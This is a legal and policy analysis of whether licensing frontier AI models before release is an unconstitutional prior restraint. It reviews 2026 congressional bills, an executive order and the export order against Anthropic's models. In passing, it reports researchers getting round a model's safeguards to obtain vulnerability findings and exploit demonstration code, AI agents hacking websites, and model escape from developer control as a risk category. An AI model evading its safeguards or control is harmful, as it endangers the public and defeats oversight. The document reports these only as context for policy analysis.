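# Pre-Deployment Licensing of Frontier AI Models and the First Amendment Rule Against Prior Restraint

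## Licensing before release and the rule against prior restraint

Pre-deployment licensing requires a developer to get a government body's permission before releasing an AI model. Several bills in the US Congress would impose this requirement on the most capable models. Critics say it would be a prior restraint, meaning a government order or permit requirement that bars expression before it occurs. US courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, but how that presumption applies to AI is unsettled. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech or whether the text a language model produces is speech.

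In June 2026, OpenAI was ready to launch a new model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, cited security concerns and asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time a US administration had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. By July 8, the administration had cleared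 a broad launch.

Formally, OpenAI could have refused. Under a licensing statute, launching on June 26 without approval would have been an offense, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The constitutional objection is to that ban on release without approval.

### What a developer releases

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The category changes as models improve, so each law or bill has to set its own threshold. Models differ mostly in their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how the weights start out random and how training on very large amounts of data turns them into something that can write software or pass a bar exam.

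Developers release models in two main ways. With API access, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or cut a customer off. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, and anyone can then run or alter the model. Because nobody can recall published weights, an official who wrongly approves a model can still correct the mistake only if the model was released through an API. If the government refused a license, it would be forbidding the developer to run a service in the first case and to publish a file in the second.

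### Licensing and the other tools

Licensing differs from other ways of regulating a model because the developer must wait for an official's decision, and the official can refuse. People often use the word more loosely.

| Tool | What the developer must do | May it release without permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Apply, meet the law's tests and wait for a decision | No |
| Registration | Tell the government about itself or its model | Yes, once it has registered |
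| Mandatory disclosure | Publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents | Yes |
| Audit | Let an outside body check its practices | Yes, unless the law makes a pass a condition of release |
| Liability after harm | Pay damages or penalties if the release hurts someone | Yes |
| Withdrawal order | Take down a model that is already out | Yes, until the order comes |

Registration and audit requirements can easily become licensing. This happens once the agency may refuse to register someone, or once a developer has to pass the audit before launch. Smith distinguishes three stages at which a license could be required (assembling the chips, training the model, and deploying it) and warns that a license for deployment alone would do nothing about a model that a rival country steals during training.

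American governments have so far mostly used the lighter tools. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier-model laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The main example of a withdrawal is federal. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the company had already released. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, even those living in the US, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down (Londoño, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, 2026).

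Smith argues for licensing on the grounds that if a model could help cause a catastrophe, acting only after the harm would be too late. Opponents answer that requiring approval before release provides less safety than it seems to. In a May 2026 Politico newsletter that Encode, an AI policy group, republished, former Federal Trade Commission technologist Neil Chilson warned of a "false sense of security", since laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a technology that people will use in many settings. In the same newsletter, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that many of the worst risks come from how companies use models internally, which restrictions on release don't address.

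Licensing also poses practical difficulties. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible for AI. A shorter version, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, estimates that the agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards needed for licensing would take months if not years to set up, and warns that the burden could entrench a few rich companies. It adds that many of these problems also affect the other three tools. These difficulties do not make licensing unconstitutional, but they bear indirectly on the constitutional question, because a court applying a demanding test will want to know whether a less restrictive tool would have worked.

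### Why a bar in advance counts as worse

In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as agency or court orders that forbid particular communications in advance. The classic example is an injunction against publishing an article. The other main form is the permit system, in which an official grants or denies permission to communicate. A licensing law for models would be a prior restraint of this second kind if it restrained expression at all.

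Unlike a prior restraint, later punishment applies only after publication. The victim of a libel can sue the newspaper that printed it, and a prosecutor can charge a seller of obscene books. A legislature that may punish a certain kind of publication may still lack the power to make publishers get approval first.

Suspicion of prior restraint is older than the Constitution. Until 1695, England licensed all printing presses and printers, and nothing could be published without approval from state or church authorities, according to CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a primer from a US congressional commission. Modern courts start from what the Supreme Court calls a "heavy presumption" against any system of prior restraint, which the government must overcome. The Court has also called prior restraint "the most serious and the least tolerable infringement" of First Amendment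 rights, as quoted in FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment*.

One reason prior restraint is considered so much worse than a fine or a prison sentence is its effect on the audience. Speech that the state punishes afterward has at least reached people, who can judge both the speech and the punishment. When a censor stops it beforehand, as Freedom Forum's *Prior Restraint* puts it, "we never even get to hear the idea". Something similar could happen with AI models. Toner notes that obstacles to release lengthen the time in which a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine.

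Licensing also changes who decides. A prosecutor has to prove a case about a specific publication, usually to a jury. Under a permit system, an official decides, often out of public view, and the speaker has to go to court to undo a refusal. That leaves room for favoritism and retaliation. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that people use to create expression. From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release, though it offers no evidence that anyone has done so.

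Review before publication can suppress speech through delay, even when the government eventually approves it. A news story approved a month late has lost most of its value. The waits for AI have been short so far. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited preview and that the presidential order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government early access for up to 30 days before a wider release. A 12-day delay can seriously hurt a company when its rivals are releasing products. It is harder to say whether the delay deprives the public of any speech, which depends on whether a model is more like a newspaper or a machine.

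Censors also have an incentive to refuse. People blame officials for approvals that go wrong but seldom notice unnecessary refusals. Refusing takes little effort, since the government need not gather evidence of harm or win a trial. A permit system therefore tends to block things that no prosecutor would have bothered to pursue.

Some legal scholars think the distinction between prior restraint and later punishment is overdrawn. The threat of a ruinous penalty can silence a speaker as surely as a censor can, and since the Sedition Act of 1798 officials have defended harsh punishments on the ground that they were not "previous" restraints. The preference for later punishment also assumes that later punishment works, which is mostly true for libel. But if an open-weight model helps someone build a biological weapon, a lawsuit afterward cannot recall the model or bring back the people killed.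 The traditional reasoning fits AI least well in such cases.

### Rules about content and rules about everything else

Courts also classify speech rules by whether they are based on content, regardless of timing. A content-based rule applies because of what someone is expressing. Mark and Scher give the example of a state law that bans images of cannabis from public service announcements. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, upholding them only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Only a few rules pass this test.

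The justification for a content-neutral rule does not refer to the message. If the state instead banned all televised public service announcements after 10 p.m., whatever their subject, a court would normally apply intermediate scrutiny. The ban would survive if it served an important interest, did not burden much more speech than necessary, and left people other reasonable ways to communicate. It would not have to be the least restrictive means. Mark and Scher list highway safety and energy conservation among the interests courts have accepted as important, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify easily.

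A permit system can be content-based or content-neutral. A city that requires a permit for every large gathering in a park, regardless of its cause, is not judging any message, and courts demand less elaborate procedures of it than of a film censor. A license for AI models could resemble either system, depending on what the tests measure. Mark and Scher expect approval rules for models to contain elements of both.

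### The objection in five premises

Stated as an argument, the objection to a licensing measure runs as follows:

1. The measure bars a developer from releasing a model until officials approve it.
2. Courts presume that such a bar on expression is invalid.
3. Neither the exception for grave harm, which comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), nor procedural safeguards of the kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) rescue the measure.
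4. Releasing a model is protected expression.
5. The measure regulates that expression and not merely conduct.

If all five hold, the measure is unconstitutional. A defender needs to defeat only one, but how much the defender wins depends greatly on which one.

If a measure does not actually bar release, premise 1 is false and the prior-restraint argument fails, though other speech claims remain. Disclosure laws, for instance, can face First Amendment scrutiny because they compel companies to publish information, as Lawfare explains. The Cato Institute adds that "voluntary" standards, required disclosures and aggressive outside audits can together push developers to narrow the lawful speech their models will produce. Withdrawal orders are harder to classify because they come after launch but forbid future distribution, as an injunction does. A government therefore cannot be sure of avoiding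 the doctrine by waiting until a model is released. The label a government gives a measure settles little. The June 2026 order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing", while Londoño calls the resulting process "a licensing system in disguise".

Premise 2 is well settled for censorship of the press or of films. It could still fail for some other licensing requirements, because states license many businesses for health and safety reasons unrelated to speech. If a court put AI models in that group, the licensing rule would no longer be presumed unconstitutional, and the court would ask the usual question of whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral.

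If premise 3 fails, the measure would stand even though it restrains protected expression in advance. An exception for grave and immediate harm might justify stopping one demonstrably dangerous model, while procedural safeguards might justify a standing system that reviews every frontier model. Mark and Scher think approval rules would probably survive on the second ground if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, courts can review them, and the government has to justify each refusal. They favor restricting dangerous models, and a note accompanying the revised version of the paper, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), calls the analysis a starting point, so their forecast is best read as a sympathetic legal estimate.

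Supporters of licensing would gain the most by winning on premise 4. If releasing a model is not expression in any sense, the First Amendment does not apply, and the remaining questions are whether Congress has authorized the agency to act and whether the agency treats applicants fairly. But a court might consider a model's algorithms, outputs and weights separately. Mark and Scher expect protection for the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and for text that people produce with a model's help, but not for the weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and shape a model's guardrails. A judge could accept much of that argument and still doubt that the weights, which are a file of numbers, are speech.

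Premise 5 fails if the law targets something other than expression. A fire inspector may close a bookshop with faulty wiring, and the owner has no prior-restraint claim merely because the shop sells books. On this view, a safety test checks what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and any effect on speech is incidental. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny at most. Mark and Scher lean toward this view but concede the difficulty that current language models do almost everything by producing text, which a person then reads or a program turns into an action.

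## What the licensing bills in Congress would require

The prior-restraint objection begins with the claim that a measure bars a model's release until officials approve it, and the bills before Congress differ on that point. As of early December 2026, none had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, is the clearest example of a license. Most of the others would make developers hand over their models for testing, or would let an official halt a model that looks dangerous. A useful test for each bill is whether a developer may launch if the government does nothing.

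### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, treated licensing as one option for making developers follow safety standards, alongside self-certification and enforcement by a supervisor. Official interest then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think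 tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, whereas the federal government later worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: taking part in tests

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on September 29, 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It covers any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to do this. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This stops the department from expanding its own authority, but it also makes the threshold slow to change. Computing power is also a rough proxy for danger, because as training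 methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from fewer operations and stay under the threshold.

The bill would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. A covered developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, supply whatever the department needs to run it. The department could ask for:

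- the system's underlying code
- the training data
- the model weights
- the interface engine or other software that implements the system
- detailed information about the training and the model's architecture

These duties start before training begins, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to begin a training run. The definition also includes anyone who substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use, so a small firm that heavily reworked a very large open-weight model could owe the same duties as the company that trained it.

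Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both duties. Deployment means releasing, selling or giving access to the system outside the developer's custody, and the definition expressly includes open-source release. A company that kept a model for its own use would still have to participate in the program, but the ban on deployment would not apply to it. The fine for violating the duties or the ban would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

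S. 2938 requires developers to participate in testing and cooperate with it, but sets no standard that a model must pass. If the department's testers found that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, they would give the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures, and the program could recommend ways to contain the system. But the department could not block the model's release because of that finding, and a developer that had participated and cooperated could still publish it.

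Other parts of the bill also suggest that it would not create a license. Its stated purpose is to supply Congress with data for later decisions. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends, among other things, "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". There would be little reason to ask for those recommendations if the bill had already created a license. The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks and could escape their control. The bill names nationalization as one option. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

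The bill does not define "participate", set a deadline for finishing the tests, or provide a certificate to show that a developer has complied. This leaves unclear whether a developer could release its model before testing ends. If testing took six months and the developer released its model in the second, it could argue that it had cooperated with every request so far. The department could answer that a developer who leaves an evaluation partway through has not participated in it. If the department were right, the four months of noncompliance would cost the developer at least $120 million, so a cautious company would probably wait.

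The department could therefore delay a release by asking for more material or testing slowly, without ever issuing a refusal. This is the best argument for calling S. 2938 a licensing bill, and it has some force. Still, nothing in the bill's text would support an official who admitted to stalling because the model was dangerous. The developer could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act and lets courts order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably. That remedy is slow for a company whose rivals are launching, but it distinguishes the bill from one that lets officials refuse a release.

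### The Warner bill: a 21-day wait

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would require a provider to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Access includes the weights and the software needed to run them. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*.

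The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or that someone could modify to do so. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the technical evaluations for deciding which abilities count. Its members would include officials and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. This definition could catch a dangerous model that took little computing power to train, which S. 2938 would miss. It is harder to apply, though, because a company can count its training operations but may not know what others could modify its model to do. The bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to let providers contest the need to put a model on a new federal registry, but it has no matching procedure for contesting the duty to give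 the NSA access.

During the 21 days, companies that run critical infrastructure could test the model in a secure facility to see how it affects their own systems. The NSA would share guidance based on testing before release, and the bill describes both the guidance and any response to it as voluntary. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests. The bill also does not explain what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days or if the provider disputes the results. A provider that had given access and registered its model could launch on schedule regardless of the NSA's findings.

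The bill would fine only a provider that broke the access rule, so a company that gave access on time would owe nothing even if the guidance never came. A violator, though, would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance", which makes the guidance sound like a permit. The fine could keep growing until the NSA issued guidance, and the bill gives the NSA no date for doing so.

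Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give a company seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and showing that it had given the NSA access. The bill does not specify whether a company that had already published the weights could meet the withdrawal requirement by ceasing to distribute them.

### The FRONTIER Act: audits and an emergency stop

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on a bill that relies mainly on disclosure and outside audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier draft already included safety reports before deployment and federally licensed auditors, and that some in the industry objected to its auditing and data-sharing rules. Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors,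 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as S. 2938 but counts later rounds of training as well as the original one. It then sorts developers by size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and publishing a model's weights can count as such a modification. The heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years:

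| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

An independent verification organization is a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill does not require a license for the models themselves. The assessor would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk, but the bill would not require a favorable report before release. After an unfavorable report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommended corrections, and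 the assessor would have another seven to assess that response. The developer would also have to publish the report, with redactions. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the penalty for breaking these rules at up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill's earlier sections fit its sponsors' description of it as a contrast to licensing, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue the order before or after launch and apply it to the whole model or only one channel. For example, the order could forbid an open-weight release without restricting API access.

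A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. "Imminent" is defined less specifically, as "present or impending", so a Secretary would have some room to decide how close the danger must be.

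An order would normally go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and issues a provisional order. If the danger is too close, the Secretary may skip the notice but has to explain why in writing.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
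3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding before then.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for further periods of up to 90 days, each time on a new finding based on current facts.

The official who issued the order, or a hearing officer whom that official picks, would decide the case, which limits the hearing's independence. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a developer could wait up to 45 days without any judge examining the evidence against its model. A claim that section 8 itself violates the Constitution could go to court sooner. The text is less clear about whether a developer could also go to court sooner if it accepts the law but argues that a particular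 order violates its rights.

If a developer sued over a final order, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., would have to set a schedule within 10 days. It could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, a judge asks whether the Secretary had a rational basis for the decision and does not reassess how dangerous the model is. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A developer that violated the order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison. A developer that ignored a final order could not argue in the penalty case that the order was invalid.

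The same section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this clause had been law in June 2026, the White House could not have relied on such a risk when it pressed OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though it might have relied on a lesser security concern.

The July bill would let the Secretary forbid a release in advance, but it would not generally require developers to ask permission. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, that Trahan later revised the bill and that by December Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It also drops a concession to industry that would have stopped states from imposing their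 own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and it does not override stronger state laws.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act: standards and approval

Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act as part of a larger package, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the bills, it comes closest to a licensing requirement. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the model, as in the FRONTIER Act, but completing an assessment would not be enough to allow its release. If the regulator did not act, the developer could not release the model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current practice,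 which rests on an executive order and a voluntary accord.

Two weeks earlier, on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had outlined another bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office. Their SAFE AI Act followed as a discussion draft, which they are circulating for comment. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three current proposals, ahead of the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act.

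Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before either internal or external deployment, which would cover the internal uses that Toner warned about. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

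SAFE is harder to classify than MONITOR. Unlike S. 2938, it would bar a developer from deploying a model that failed the standards. But a veto system lets a developer release a model that meets the standards unless the Secretary blocks it, while a licensing system requires approval first. SAFE's classification would depend largely on whether a developer may rely on its own belief that it has met the standards or needs the evaluators to confirm it first. If it needs confirmation, SAFE would differ little from a licensing system.

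The draft would also regulate work long before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No other bill in Congress had addressed the pace of development so directly.

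Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues see the delay as the draft's biggest problem because models improve so fast. Their account of the two measures does not cover deadlines for the government's decisions, the burden of proof or appeals to court, which will determine how heavy an approval requirement is in practice.

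### Other proposals and the prospects for a vote

A group of senators had tried to reach a bipartisan deal earlier in the fall. Their September draft, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, though developers could have challenged a block in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election.

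Late that month, opponents on the Senate floor blocked a different bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before its release, more than twice the wait in Warner's bill. Like Warner's 21 days, this period would delay a launch, but it would become a license only if the board could also refuse release or extend the wait. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, continued to argue in an interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) that Congress should set rules before something "horrifying" happens.

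Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a federal Department of AI. He also wants to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he has in recent weeks called for a pause on advanced AI. A ban is stricter than a license because no developer can get permission by showing that its system is safe.

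The "kill switch" bills would create powers to withdraw a model that is already running, rather than require a license before its release. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill-switch bill in September.

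All of these proposals have faced obstacles. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites and arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported their letter and noted that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled no action before the election, and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. President Trump was publicly dismissing the danger at the time.

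Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which could help the MONITOR Act, though a Democratic majority would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto. SAFE was the only one of the three current proposals with sponsors from both parties.

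### The bills' procedures compared

The table compares the three bills introduced between September 2025 and July 2026. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July text and includes the emergency power. The rows on time limits, burden of proof and court review cover the procedures that mattered most in *Freedman*. "No provision" means the bill has no rule of its own on the point, although general federal law may supply one.

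| | S. 2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | S. 5061 (Warner) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing or deploying a system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Plan to market a model with dangerous abilities | Imminent catastrophic risk from a frontier model |
| If the government does nothing | Developer may release once it has complied; unclear if tests are unfinished | Developer may release after 21 days' access and registration | Developer may release |
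| Decision-maker | Energy Department runs the tests; no provision on who certifies compliance | NSA tests; NIST refers violations to the Attorney General | Secretary of Commerce |
| Standard for refusal | No power to refuse over test results | No power to refuse over test results | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order |
| Time limit | No provision | Access at least 21 days before release; no deadline for guidance | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable |
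| Burden of proof | No provision | Developer must show that it has cured a violation; otherwise no provision | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing |
| Court review | No provision | No provision | After a final order, under a deferential standard; some constitutional claims sooner |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to cure | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for willful violations |

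## Federal review of new models without a licensing law

While Congress debated these bills, the executive branch began reviewing new models without a licensing law. From the spring to the fall of 2026, it issued Anthropic one binding order restricting access to models. Otherwise, it relied on requests and agreements that it called voluntary. Whether review is voluntary matters to the first premise of the prior-restraint objection, because a developer that is truly free to refuse does not need permission to release a model.

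### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tests were for information only. Around the same time, the White House told Anthropic not to give more companies access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic, which was sharing the model with selected partners for cyber defense under Project Glasswing, complied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had the legal authority to do this but thought Anthropic would have been unwise to test this.

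President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework through which developers could:

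- ask the government whether a model is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30-day window comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the window gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the window is too short to find the risks.

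Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, but it protects developers less than it seems to. The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt compelled to take part could not sue for a breach of section 3(c). Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that rejecting licensing "means nothing" if models that skip the review can face severe restrictions after launch.

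### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

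The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as help with a working cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Both accounts are self-interested, but Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of Fable's safeguards than the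 order suggested.

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for some export and takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never issued one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet applied its restrictions to foreign nationals of every country. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

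Even if the department could control the models themselves, using one over the internet may not be an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a prompt and reads the answer never receives the weights or the source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copycat model, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests it could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. He finds the government's authority plausible but unsettled. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that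 many members thought existing law did not cover it.

On June 26, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

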